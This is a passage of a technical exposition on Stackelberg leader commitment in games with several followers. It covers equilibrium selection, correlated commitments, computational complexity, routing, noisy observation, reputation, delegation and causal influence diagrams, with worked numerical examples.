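Game theorists have mostly handled this uncertainty by making an assumption about which equilibrium the followers play. Let N(x) be the set of equilibria of the followers' game after commitment x. An optimistic leader assumes the followers play the equilibrium that is best for the leader, so it chooses x to maximise the largest value of u_L(x, y) over all y in N(x). A pessimistic leader assumes they play the one that is worst for it, and maximises the smallest value instead. With one follower, N(x) is the set of best responses, and the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions give strong and weak Stackelberg equilibrium, respectively.

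Together, the optimistic and pessimistic values give the range in which the leader's payoff can fall if the followers reach some equilibrium but nobody knows which. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018) point out in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* that neither treatment has to be a prediction. Using the pessimistic value, for example, doesn't require believing that followers would confer and then pick the equilibrium that hurts the leader most.

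That range is wide in the joint-or-alone game. An optimistic leader commits to joint for any h below 4 and expects 4. A pessimistic leader does the same when h is below 2, since the followers then have only one equilibrium. Once h reaches 2, both followers staying alone is an equilibrium whatever the leader does, so the pessimistic leader stays alone too and gets h. Its value therefore drops from 4 to 2 at h = 2. Randomising does not help, because a leader that joins only some of the time gives the followers even less reason to join.

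A pessimistic leader may also have to avoid commitments that would create a bad equilibrium. In an example from Coniglio and colleagues, the leader plays one of its two actions with probability ρ, and each of two followers makes a choice that I will call good or bad.

If both choose good, each follower gets 2 and the leader gets 5 + 5ρ. If both choose bad, each follower gets 0.5 and the leader gets 1. If they differ, each follower gets 1 − ρ and the leader gets nothing. Both choosing good is always an equilibrium, and the leader wants the highest possible ρ. But a follower whose partner chooses bad gets 1 − ρ from good and 0.5 from bad, so both choosing bad is also an equilibrium once ρ reaches one half.

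The optimistic leader sets ρ to 1 and expects 10. The pessimistic leader keeps ρ just under one half, where the bad equilibrium doesn't exist. Its payoff can get arbitrarily close to 7.5 but never reach it, because at exactly one half its worst case falls to 1.

Pessimism looks too cautious here. At ρ = 1, a follower prefers bad only if it thinks the other is at least 80% likely to choose bad, and the good equilibrium gives both followers four times the payoff of the bad one. If the leader thought the followers would reach the good equilibrium with probability above about 0.72, it would do better on average by setting ρ to 1.

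Optimism can be much more dangerous in another game that Coniglio and colleagues construct. One follower equilibrium exists for every ρ, and another that is better for the leader exists only when ρ is exactly one half. With one choice of their payoffs, the leader gets 1 + 99ρ in the ordinary equilibrium and 200 in the better one. An optimistic leader therefore sets ρ to one half and expects 200. If it plays 0.51 instead, the better equilibrium disappears and it gets about 51. A pessimistic leader would have set ρ to 1 and guaranteed itself 100. With a single follower, a leader can usually protect itself by moving slightly away from a tie, but in this game doing so destroys the better equilibrium.

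A leader that knows something about its followers can do better than assume the best or the worst. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) assigns each leader policy a probability distribution over the followers' joint responses, and the leader maximises its average payoff. The responses need not be equilibria, so the distribution can describe followers that are still learning or that never settle. In the joint-or-alone game with h = 3, suppose that after the commitment both followers join with probability π and otherwise both stay alone. The leader's expected payoff from the commitment is then 4π, which exceeds a guaranteed 3 when π is above three quarters. An optimistic leader in effect assumes that π is 1, and a pessimistic one that it is 0.

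Other recent work avoids the question by restricting the followers' game. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Maddux and colleagues (2025) assume a condition on payoffs that leaves the followers with only one equilibrium, and the main results of Personnat and colleagues (2026) are for followers whose payoffs do not depend on one another. These assumptions are reasonable for some markets, but they exclude games like joint-or-alone, where the followers' main difficulty is predicting each other.

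### Recommendations and payments

Besides fixing its own policy, a leader may be able to act as the mediator of a correlated equilibrium, as in Conitzer and Korzhyk's *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (2011). It draws a combination of actions and privately tells each follower its part. The leader always plays its own part as drawn, but the followers obey only if it is in their interest.

Let p(a) be the probability of combination a. The leader chooses these probabilities to

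maximise Σ_a p(a) u_L(a)

subject to Σ_{a_−i} p(a_i, a_−i) [u_i(a_i, a_−i) − u_i(a_i′, a_−i)] ≥ 0 for every follower i, every recommended action a_i and every alternative a_i′, where the sum runs over the other players' actions, including the leader's. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1.

The constraint means that a follower who is told to play a_i, and updates its beliefs about the others accordingly, can't gain by playing a_i′ instead. These are the conditions for a correlated equilibrium, except that the leader has no such constraint because it is committed. Any correlated equilibrium therefore satisfies the followers' constraints, so the leader's best correlated commitment gives it at least as high a payoff as its best correlated equilibrium. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) draws attention to this close relationship, which is hard to see if one thinks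 of commitment only as moving first.

A leader gains nothing by sending recommendations to a single follower, but can gain by sending them to two. Conitzer and Korzhyk show this with an example set in a wildlife refuge. A manager, who leads, goes to one of two open locations, A or B. A lion chooses A, B or a hiding place, and a photographer chooses A, B or home. The manager gets 2 for being where the lion is, 1 if the lion is at the other open location and 0 if it hides. The lion gets 1 if it avoids both humans and 0 otherwise. The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying home and 0 for going out without finding the lion.

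Without recommendations, the manager has to commit to one location, because the lion would hide if there were any chance of meeting the manager at both. If the manager commits to A, the lion is safe at B as long as the photographer stays home, but the photographer stays home only if the lion is at B no more than half the time. So the manager gets at most 0.5.

With recommendations, the manager tosses a coin to choose between A and B, privately sends the lion to the other one, and tells the photographer to stay home. The lion is always in the open and never meets anyone. The photographer knows only that the lion is equally likely to be in either place, and expects 1 from a trip, the same as from staying home. The manager now gets 1. This works because the lion learns the result of the coin toss from its recommendation, while the photographer does not learn it.

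However, the correlated treatment is optimistic too. The lion can get 1, its highest possible payoff, by hiding, so it has no positive reason to follow the recommendation. If it hides, the manager gets nothing. Similarly, in the joint-or-alone game with h = 3, the leader can recommend joint to both followers, but if each expects the other to ignore the recommendation, both will stay alone. The linear programme finds the best outcome that the followers would have no reason to leave, but doesn't establish that they will reach it.

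Payments can close this gap. Suppose the leader in the joint-or-alone game commits to joint and promises one follower 1.1 if that follower joins while the other stays alone. With h = 3, that follower gets 3.1 from joining alone with the leader and 4 from joining with everybody, so it joins whatever the other does. The other follower can work this out, and joins as well to get 4 instead of 3. Staying alone is no longer an equilibrium for them, and because both join, the leader never has to pay. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a leader who can commit to both payments and recommendations can compute its best commitment efficiently for any number of players.

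A second committed player would have the same effect. If two of the three commit to joint, the remaining one gets 4 from joining, which is more than h whenever h is below 4. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2019), in *Be a Leader or Become a Follower*, study when several potential leaders would agree to commit. Each can opt into a shared correlated commitment or opt out and become a follower, and the recommendations may depend on who has opted out. They prove that there is always an arrangement that no leader wants to opt out of. One such arrangement uses a correlated equilibrium of the original game whatever the leaders decide, so nobody gains by opting out. The leaders can often find a better one.

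### What each treatment costs to compute

The treatment a leader can use also depends on how long it takes to find the best commitment. The table below gives results for games whose payoffs are listed for every combination of actions.

| Assumption about the followers | Two followers | Three or more followers |
|---|---|---|
| Best equilibrium for the leader, definite actions only | efficient | efficient |
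| Worst equilibrium for the leader, definite actions only | NP-hard | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Best or worst equilibrium, followers may randomise | NP-hard, even to approximate | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Best correlated commitment | efficient | efficient |

A small extension of the method for one follower solves the optimistic problem with definite actions. Coniglio and colleagues solve a linear programme for each combination of follower actions, with constraints that make every follower's action a best response, so two followers with ten actions each need a hundred programmes. After some commitments the followers may have no equilibrium in definite actions, as in matching pennies, but in large games with random payoffs there is almost always some commitment that gives them one.

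A pessimistic leader has to know all the equilibria its commitment would allow, so it can't evaluate outcomes one at a time. Coniglio and colleagues prove that this problem is hard even with just two followers, using games in which the leader can make any non-empty subset of a list of outcomes the followers' equilibria. Three outcomes give seven such subsets, and twenty give more than a million.

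When the followers may randomise, the optimistic problem becomes hard too. Conitzer and Korzhyk note that even with the leader's policy fixed, finding the followers' Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader is NP-hard and hard to approximate. In *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers*, Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti (2017) show that the leader's problem is still this hard in polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate interactions with each of the others. Using general-purpose solvers on three-player games, they found exact optimistic solutions for games with up to 9 actions per player, or 15 in polymatrix games. For general games with more than 40 actions per player, their solutions were guaranteed to be within 35% of the best.

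The correlated problem is easy to solve relative to the size of the payoff table because it is a single linear programme, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. With twenty followers and a leader, each with two actions, it already has about two million combinations. The treatments that are easiest to compute also assume that the followers will do what suits the leader, so a leader that optimises on that assumption may be most confident where it should check what its followers actually do.

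### Moving a single equilibrium

In some games the followers have only one equilibrium, and a commitment can still improve the outcome. The economist Arthur Pigou described a simple case in 1920. Many drivers travel between two towns by one of two roads. The long road always takes one hour. The short road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Since the short road never takes more than an hour, every driver uses it, and the trip takes everyone an hour. If half of them used the long road instead, their trip would still take an hour, but the other half would need only half an hour, for an average of 0.75 hours.

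Now suppose a leader controls a share α of the traffic and tries to reduce the average travel time. If α is at most half, it sends all its drivers down the long road. The other drivers all stay on the short road, which takes 1 − α hours, so the average is α + (1 − α)² hours. This is 0.8125 hours when α is a quarter and 0.75 hours when α is half. No split of the traffic gives a lower average than 0.75, so controlling more than half brings no further improvement.

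The followers receive the whole gain. When the leader controls a quarter of the traffic, the followers' journey falls from an hour to 45 minutes, while the leader's drivers still take an hour. A fleet that cared only about its own drivers would send half of them down each road. Their average journey would fall to about 56 minutes, but the average for all traffic would be 0.89 hours instead of 0.8125. In this network, neither kind of leader is tempted to change its choice afterward, because the followers take the short road either way. Traffic improves because one agent controls a large share of it and cares about more than a single driver's journey.

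Followers can also completely cancel the effect of a commitment. Suppose that the short road is narrower and takes 2x hours. Without a leader, half the drivers use each road and everybody takes an hour. The best possible average is 0.875 hours, with three quarters of the traffic on the long road. If a leader with a quarter of the traffic sends it all down the long road, other drivers take the places it leaves on the short one until that road takes an hour again, and the average stays at one hour. The leader needs more than half of the traffic to lower the average at all, and three quarters to reach the best average.

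Tim Roughgarden proved a general guarantee in *Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies*. The leader works out the best assignment of all the traffic, then fills roads to their assigned loads, starting with the slowest under that assignment, until its own share runs out. If the leader controls a share α of the traffic, the resulting total travel time is at most 1/α times the best possible. That is a factor of 4 when the leader controls a quarter of the traffic and 2 when it controls half. When every road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic, the bound is 4/(3 + α), or about 1.23 with a quarter and 1.14 with half. In Pigou's network, the actual factors are lower, at about 1.08 and 1. With the narrower road, the factor equals the linear bound when the leader controls half.

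The guarantee requires parallel roads between the same two points. Each road's travel time must vary continuously with its own traffic and never fall as that traffic grows. The guarantee also assumes that each follower is too small to affect travel times alone, and that the leader wants to minimise total travel time. Under these conditions, no strategy can guarantee better than 1/α. Suppose the leader controls a quarter of the traffic, and the short road takes almost no time until it carries nearly three quarters of the drivers, then slows sharply to an hour at three quarters. The best assignment puts slightly more than a quarter of the drivers on the long road, for an average of just over a quarter of an hour. But the followers alone are enough to fill the short road until it takes an hour, so everybody takes an hour wherever the leader sends its drivers.

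## When a commitment is seen and believed

The results so far assume that the leader can't revise its policy, that the followers see the policy and expect it to last, and that nobody else is committing at the same time. If the leader can revise its policy freely, its announcement may be worthless, as in the Letchford-Conitzer game. Smaller departures from these assumptions have less obvious effects. Some barely reduce the leader's payoff, while others leave the leader worse off than if it had never tried to lead.

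### Bagwell's noisy signal

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the first mover of Stackelberg's model but let the second mover occasionally misread the first mover's action. He concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first. In his example, each player chooses between S, the Stackelberg action, and C, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, whose model of competition has firms choose their outputs simultaneously. The leader's payoff comes first:

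| | S | C |
|---|---|---|
| **S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Playing C earns the leader one point more than playing S, whatever the follower does, and the follower wants to match the leader. If they choose simultaneously, both play C and get 4. If the follower sees the leader play S first, it plays S too, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose that the follower sees the leader's action correctly only 99% of the time, and that the follower is certain the leader will play S. If it sees C, it concludes that it has misread the action and plays S anyway. The leader can then get 6 by switching to C, so the leader can't be playing S for certain in any equilibrium. If the follower is instead certain that the leader will play C, it plays C whatever it sees, so the leader gains nothing by switching to S. Both players choosing C is therefore the only equilibrium in which neither randomizes,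 however rare the errors are.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, that the conclusion depends on ignoring mixed equilibria. Suppose the leader plays S with probability 0.99. When the follower sees C, the leader is then equally likely to have played S or C. The follower loses one point for a wrong guess either way, so it is indifferent between its actions. It can play S whenever it sees S, and about 49% of the time when it sees C. The leader then expects 4.99 from either action, so it has no reason to change its probabilities. This equilibrium gets closer to the Stackelberg outcome as the noise shrinks.

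In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1% of the time and has an expected payoff of 4.01. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computes all three equilibria and varies the accuracy of the signal. Among signals that are right more often than not, the equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome exists only if the signal is at least 75% accurate. Below that, the follower's behaviour can't depend strongly enough on the leader's action to make up for the one point of payoff that the leader gives up by playing S.

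So a little noise brings back the selection problem. The leader could count on 5 with perfect observation, but with noise it may get 4, 4.01 or 4.99, depending on which equilibrium the players reach.

### What people and learning rules do with the noise

Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a selection theory, based partly on Harsanyi and Selten's, that picks the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. Many learning rules instead favour the outcome in which everyone plays C. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, study populations of leaders and followers that gradually shift towards strategies with higher payoffs in a game with the same structure. Under a broad class of such rules, the all-C outcome has a basin of attraction that does not vanish as the noise goes to zero. In a finite population with rare random changes of strategy, C prevails in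 the long run once the population is larger than one divided by the noise level, which is 100 agents at 1% noise. The only rule they analyse that always leads to the Stackelberg outcome has agents continuously switch to a best response to the whole population's current behaviour, and they consider the information this requires somewhat unrealistic.

Human subjects did better than these results would suggest. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had 120 economics students play a similar game for five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. A chip drawn from an urn determined whether the follower received the right signal. Each version of the game had 20 leaders, and the table gives the number who played S:

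| Chance of a wrong signal | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

With 10% noise, most leaders started with C, as Bagwell's argument would predict, but many changed as they gained experience. Huck and Müller suspect that the leaders with perfect signals switched actions out of boredom. The students also learned the true outcome after each round, so followers could learn how often the signals were right. Five rounds with this much feedback are very different from the long run that Oechssler and Schlag describe, and the experiment doesn't show where a large population of learning programs would end up.

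A similar problem arises when the follower can see the leader's action perfectly but has to pay to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including Stackelberg's duopoly, even a small cost of looking reduces the equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the action were invisible. A follower who is sure of the leader's output won't pay to check it, so the leader chooses the output it would choose if both firms moved simultaneously. Commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes and are less likely to make a mistake the more it lowers their payoff.

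Bagwell's game is less fragile, because mixed equilibria can preserve the value of commitment here too. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.1. If the leader plays S 90% of the time, the follower is indifferent between looking and playing S without looking. If the follower looks half the time, the leader averages 5, the full Stackelberg payoff, from either S or C. But there is still an equilibrium in which both play C and the follower doesn't look. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower can give up some payoff for a more precise signal.

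When observation is noisy, mixed equilibria do not always bring the leader close to the outcome under perfect observation. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) shows that none do when leaders must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price. For games with several leaders and followers, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that at least one of the noise-free outcomes approximately survives small noise, provided that the payoffs have no special coincidences.

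### Seeing an action and seeing a policy

In the mixed equilibria above, the leader is indifferent between the actions it mixes, and the follower infers the probabilities from the equilibrium without the leader having committed to them. Committing to a mixture is harder than committing to an action, because a single action is only one draw from the mixture. If a guard visits the north gate tonight, the guard's policy could be to go there every night or one night in five.

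If the follower sees the leader's randomly drawn action before choosing, the leader may lose the benefit of randomising, as in matching pennies. LaPorte, Pracher and Pal (2026), in *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*, study repeated two-action games in which one player sees the other's move in each round before choosing. For six major classes of equilibrium, seeing the move gives that player no profitable way to deviate. In these equilibria, behaviour depends only on the previous round, and neither player randomises as long as both follow their strategies. The result does not always extend to games with more actions or to strategies with longer memories.

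A follower that sees only past draws has to estimate the policy. Suppose the Letchford-Conitzer game has been played 100 times, and the follower takes the observed frequency of T as its probability. If the leader plays T with probability 0.66, just below the two-thirds threshold, the observed frequency will still exceed the threshold by chance about 46% of the time, and the follower will then play L. This lowers the leader's expected payoff from 3.66 to about 2.7. If the leader plays T with probability 0.55, the follower makes this mistake only about 1% of the time, and the leader's expected payoff is about 3.5. So the leader may need a much larger safety margin when the follower has to infer the policy from behaviour than when it can read the policy.

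### Reputation in place of a binding commitment

A leader that can't bind itself may still convince followers by behaving consistently. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once. They assume that the opponents assign some positive probability, however small, to the long-lived player being a type that always plays the Stackelberg action. An ordinary player can then build a reputation by imitating that type.

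For example, suppose the players have Bagwell's payoffs and choose simultaneously in each round. Each new follower sees all the leader's past actions, and the first follower thinks there is a 1% chance that the leader is the committed type, which always plays S. A follower plays S if it thinks the leader is more than 50% likely to play S, so a follower who plays C must have thought this at most 50% likely. If the leader plays S in that round, then by Bayes' rule the next follower's probability that the leader is the committed type is at least twice as high. Six doublings raise this probability from 1% to 64%, after which every follower plays S. An ordinary leader that always plays S will therefore meet at most six followers who play C.

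In the worst case these six come first, and the leader gets 3 from each and 5 from everyone afterwards. If γ is its discount factor, its average discounted payoff is at least 3(1 − γ⁶) + 5γ⁶, or 3 + 2γ⁶. Since the leader could always choose to imitate the committed type, it must earn at least this much in every Nash equilibrium. In general, the bound is

(1 − γ^k) × the leader's lowest payoff + γ^k × its Stackelberg payoff,

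where k is the largest number of followers who can fail to respond as if to a committed leader. As γ approaches 1, the bound approaches the Stackelberg payoff. The leader can guarantee itself 4 by always playing C, so with a 1% prior the reputation bound improves on that only if γ is above about 0.89. A lower prior requires more patience:

| Initial probability of the committed type | Most followers who can play C | Bound at γ = 0.9 | Bound at γ = 0.99 |
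|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 4.46 | 4.94 |
| 1% | 6 | 4.06 | 4.88 |
| one in a million | 19 | 3.27 | 4.65 |

For this theorem, Manea's *Reputation* defines the Stackelberg payoff slightly differently from the version used earlier, as the most the leader can secure by committing to a single action when the follower breaks ties against the leader. Manea also notes that when everybody is certain the leader is ordinary, a patient leader can have a wide range of equilibrium payoffs, including poor ones. A small doubt about the leader's type rules out the poor ones, so reputation acts as a form of equilibrium selection.

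The argument requires that followers can learn what the leader does. Levine and Fudenberg note that the result needs modification when the players do not move simultaneously, because different strategies may then look the same. For example, a customer who never buys from a shop never learns whether its goods are good, so the shop can't build a reputation for quality with people who stay away. But followers don't need to see the leader's strategy directly. According to *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), a very patient leader can still expect close to its Stackelberg payoff, for almost all payoffs, if followers can identify its strategy statistically from the observed outcomes. This version of the theorem covers reputations for randomising.

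The theorem also assumes that each follower cares only about its own round. A long-lived follower may resist today because of what it expects the leader to do later. For such followers, *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* gives a bound that is generally lower than Levine and Fudenberg's.

The leader must also stay in the game long enough to benefit. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that play may end before followers believe the leader, as when a successful currency attack topples a central bank that was trying to prove its resolve. If each of the six bad rounds in the example had a 50% chance of ending the game, the leader would get through all six less than 2% of the time.

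### Delegating the decision

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how someone can also make a commitment believable by handing the decision to a person who wants to follow through. A threat that the person making it would rather not carry out becomes credible if the person in charge is known to enjoy carrying it out.

In Bagwell's game, suppose the owner of the leading firm hires a manager who cares about the firm's payoff and also gets a bonus worth 1.5 for playing S. If the follower plays S, the manager gets 6.5 from S and 6 from C. If the follower plays C, the manager gets 4.5 from S and 4 from C, so S is always better. A follower that knows this plays S, and the firm earns 5 before paying the manager. Economists have used the same idea to explain why shareholders might reward managers for something other than profit.

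However, the owner would now like to privately pay the manager to switch to C. If the follower plays S, the switch gains the firm 1, and the manager needs only 0.5 to make up for the lost bonus. A follower that suspects such a deal has reason to ignore the public contract. Delegation therefore works only if followers can see the manager's incentives and trust that nobody has secretly changed them.

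A program could also act as the delegate. If its owner published the code, or fixed and released the weights of a trained model, followers could run it many times and measure the probability of each action instead of inferring it from a few past actions. They would still need to know that the owner was running that version and couldn't replace it after they had responded.

### When the leader can only rule things out

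Many real commitments leave the leader some freedom. A fishing company that sends out twenty boats has shown its competitors the most it can catch, but not how much it will catch. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Commitment*, model such cases by having the leader publicly pick a set of actions from a given list. Both players then choose their actions simultaneously, the leader from the set it picked.

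Committing can help the leader even if it can't commit to its favourite action. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. If both choose freely, each produces 5/11 and earns about 0.124. A leader that could commit to any quantity would produce 1 and earn 0.4. Suppose instead that it can only decide whether to install equipment that forces it to produce at least 1.5. If it installs the equipment, it produces exactly 1.5, the follower produces nothing, and the leader earns 0.15, which is far below 0.4 but more than the 0.124 it would earn without committing.

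A different restriction can hurt the leader. Suppose it can either install equipment that limits it to quantities above 1/8 and up to 1/3, or turn the equipment down, which leaves it free to produce any quantity outside that range. If it turns the equipment down, both firms produce 5/11 in one equilibrium, as before. In another, the follower expects the leader to produce only 1/8 and produces about 0.73 itself. The leader would then like to produce about 0.23, but it ruled that out by turning down the equipment. Producing 1/8 earns it 0.0245 and producing just over 1/3 earns about 0.0236, so it stays at 1/8 and the follower's expectation is correct. A leader that expects this second equilibrium installs the equipment, produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081, a third less than if it had no opportunity to commit.

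The same thing can happen when the leader's options overlap. Two firms that want to be near each other choose locations between 0 and 1. Without commitment, there are equilibria with both firms at 0, at 1/2 or at 1, each of which gives the leader 0.5. Suppose the leader must rule out the quarter of the line at one end or the other. If it rules out everything above 3/4, the follower may expect it to locate at 3/4 and respond by locating at 1. The leader's best choice is then 3/4, where it gets only 0.344. Ruling out everything below 1/4 can lead to the mirror image of this outcome, so the leader may get less than in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game whichever end it rules out.

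In both examples the players' expectations cause the damage, and a better equilibrium exists. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that the leader gets at least its highest simultaneous-move payoff under any list of options if the players always reach the leader's best equilibrium after it picks a set. Even without that assumption, the leader gets at least its lowest simultaneous-move payoff if its options are intervals that don't overlap. For other lists, the ability to commit more precisely doesn't necessarily help. The leader may do better with no commitment device than with a poorly chosen one if followers can settle on an equilibrium that is bad for the leader.

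### More than one leader

Commitment can also go wrong when others commit too. In Stackelberg's duopoly, each firm would like to produce the leader's output while the other cuts back. If both commit to that output, the price in the textbook version falls to cost and both firms earn nothing, instead of the 1.78 million each would have earned if neither had tried to lead.

The two friends who prefer different restaurants face the same danger. If each commits to their own favourite before learning what the other has done, they eat apart and both get 0. Suppose each has to decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to commit to their favourite or wait. If one commits and the other waits, they get 2 and 1. If both wait, suppose they play the mixed equilibrium and expect 0.67 each. There are then two equilibria in which one friend commits and the other waits, and a third in which each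 commits with probability 4/7. In the third, they both commit, and so eat apart, about a third of the time. Their average payoff is still 0.86 each, which is better than 0.67, but they now have to settle who leads instead of which restaurant to choose.

van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, study this choice in general. Each player can move in the first of two periods, which forces an opponent who waits to respond, or wait until the second and respond to what the other has done. They find that most mixed equilibria of the original game do not survive when players have this choice. In the restaurant game, it's easy to see why the friends wouldn't both wait and then randomise. If either expected the other to wait, they could commit and get 2 instead of 0.67.

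Leaders can avoid clashes by agreeing on a joint commitment, but one of them may gain by leaving the agreement. In the opt-in model of Castiglioni and colleagues, the leaders decide publicly and in turn whether to opt in, and they start a new round whenever one leaves. The agreement can depend on who has left and in what order, so it can deter a leader from leaving by lowering the payoff that leader would get as a follower.

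Such a punishment has the same weakness as the shop's threat of a price war. In one of Castiglioni and colleagues' examples, the agreement is stable because of what the first leader would do if the second left. But the first leader would get 0 by carrying out this plan and 1 by leaving too, so the second has little reason to fear it. They therefore also consider a stricter condition, under which no remaining leader would want to leave after any sequence of departures. They prove that there is always an agreement that meets this condition and can't be improved for one leader without hurting another or breaking the condition. In some games, however, every such agreement would waste some of the remaining leaders' payoff after at least one possible departure.

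## Commitment as an intervention in an influence diagram

The leader in the Letchford-Conitzer game can commit to B in public, commit to B in secret, or stay free to choose. The payoff table is the same in each case, because it lists actions and payoffs but not what each player knew when choosing a policy. An influence diagram can represent the difference if it includes the agents' policies as well as their actions.

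### Nodes, arrows and decision rules

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Decision analysts first drew them for a single decision-maker, and Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended them to several agents in 2003. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) restates Koller and Milch's definitions and builds a causal version on them.

A multi-agent influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for events that no agent controls, decision nodes for the agents' choices, and utility nodes for their payoffs. An arrow from one node to a chance or utility node means that the second node's value depends on the first. An arrow from one node to a decision node means that the agent sees the first node's value before choosing. The arrows must not form a loop.

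The influence diagram for the Letchford-Conitzer game has four nodes. D1 is the leader's choice between T and B, D2 is the follower's choice between L and R, and U1 and U2 are their payoffs. Each decision has an arrow to both payoffs. There is no arrow between D1 and D2 because neither player sees the other's action. The diagram has no chance nodes.

A decision rule gives the probability of each action for every combination of values the agent might see. An agent's policy consists of the rules for all its decisions. In this game the players see nothing before choosing, so the leader's rule is a probability p of playing T, and the follower's is a probability q of playing L.

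Once every decision has a rule, the probability of any complete outcome is a product with one factor per node:

Pr(outcome) = Π Pr(v | parents of V) × Π π_D(d | parents of D),

where the first product runs over the chance and utility nodes and the second over the decisions. For the Letchford-Conitzer game, this gives the leader an expected payoff of 3 + p − 2q. The leader gains from a higher p whatever the follower does, and loses two points if the follower switches from R to L. Commitment can therefore help the leader only by lowering q.

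### Which decision rules matter to which

Koller and Milch call one decision rule strategically relevant to another if changing the first can change which choices of the second are optimal. Their test for this uses only the diagram's arrows.

We can test whether the leader's rule matters to the follower by adding a node Π1 for the rule, with an arrow into D1. We then treat D2 and anything the follower sees before choosing as known. The leader's rule is relevant if an open path connects Π1 to one of the follower's payoffs that D2 can affect. A path may follow arrows in either direction. A known node closes the path unless both of the path's arrows at that node point into it. A node with both arrows pointing into it closes the path unless its value, or the value of something further downstream, is known.

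In the Letchford-Conitzer game, the path from Π1 through D1 to U2 is open because the follower doesn't know D1. The leader's decision rule is therefore relevant to the follower's, and by the same reasoning the follower's is relevant to the leader's. A relevance graph has one node for each decision rule and an arrow from each rule to every rule it is relevant to. Here the arrows run both ways, so neither rule can be worked out before the other.

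The test covers every set of payoffs that fits the same diagram. With the actual payoffs, the leader prefers T whatever the follower does, so the follower's rule doesn't affect the leader's best response. But the rule does affect it in the stag hunt, which has the same diagram.

If the follower could see the leader's action, as in the visible first move discussed earlier, the diagram would have an extra arrow from D1 to D2. Seeing D1 would close the path from Π1 to U2, because once the follower has seen B, it no longer matters how likely B was. The only arrow left in the relevance graph would then run from the follower's rule to the leader's, so one could find the follower's best response to each action and then the leader's best action.

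Koller and Milch's test assumes that an agent would respond well even to actions that the other agent never takes. Nash equilibrium doesn't require this, so a Nash equilibrium can include the shop's empty threat of a price war. Hammond and colleagues therefore add a second test for ordinary best responses. Under that test, the leader's rule remains relevant even when the follower sees the leader's action, because the rule determines which actions the follower will face.

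### Adding the policies to the graph

A mechanised graph gives every node in the diagram a new parent, called its mechanism. The mechanism of a decision node is its decision rule. The mechanism of any other node is the set of numbers that fixes its probabilities or payoffs. An arrow runs from a mechanism to a decision rule if the mechanism is relevant to that rule.

For the Letchford-Conitzer game, this adds the players' decision rules, Π1 and Π2, and their payoff tables, Θ1 and Θ2. Each player's payoff table has an arrow to that player's rule, and the two rules have arrows to each other. The leader's payoff table has no arrow to the follower's rule, because a follower that already knows the leader's policy learns nothing useful from the reasons for it.

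The graph also needs an assumption about how agents choose their rules. For each decision, Hammond and colleagues specify a rationality relation, which lists the acceptable rules for each setting of the mechanisms that point to the decision's rule. There can be several acceptable rules because an agent may be indifferent between them. The usual choice of relation is best response, but it could also allow any rule whose expected payoff is within a small margin of the best. A rational outcome is a set of rules that satisfies every agent's relation. If each agent has one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria. A game may therefore have several rational outcomes, and the graph doesn't determine which one the agents reach.

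A causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram whose arrows represent causes, so changing a variable from outside can affect only the variables downstream of it, whatever policies the agents use. In causal inference, do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside and removing the influences that would normally determine it.

### Cutting the arrows into the leader's rule

A commitment to policy π is the intervention do(Π1 = π). In the Letchford-Conitzer game, it removes the arrows into Π1 from the leader's payoff table and from the follower's rule, so the leader's policy no longer responds to anything in the game. The arrow from Π1 to Π2 remains, so the follower still adapts to the leader, but it now faces a single-agent problem because the leader's policy is fixed.

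If the leader commits to B, this gives the familiar result that the follower plays R and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to playing T with probability two thirds, the follower is indifferent. Mishra and colleagues report only the leader's highest possible payoff from that commitment, because in their derivation the follower plays R in a tie.

The intervention comes from outside the graph, so the graph doesn't represent the leader's choice of commitment. To find the Stackelberg equilibrium, one works out the result of do(Π1 = π) for every π and picks the π that gives the leader the best result. Linear programmes do this efficiently, and the diagram doesn't replace them.

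Intervening on the leader's policy is different from observing it. The leader plays T in the only equilibrium of the original game, so observing a policy of B is inconsistent with equilibrium, and what the follower does in that case is undefined. The follower's response to do(Π1 = B) is defined, because the intervention sets the leader's policy to B without requiring that the leader would have chosen it.

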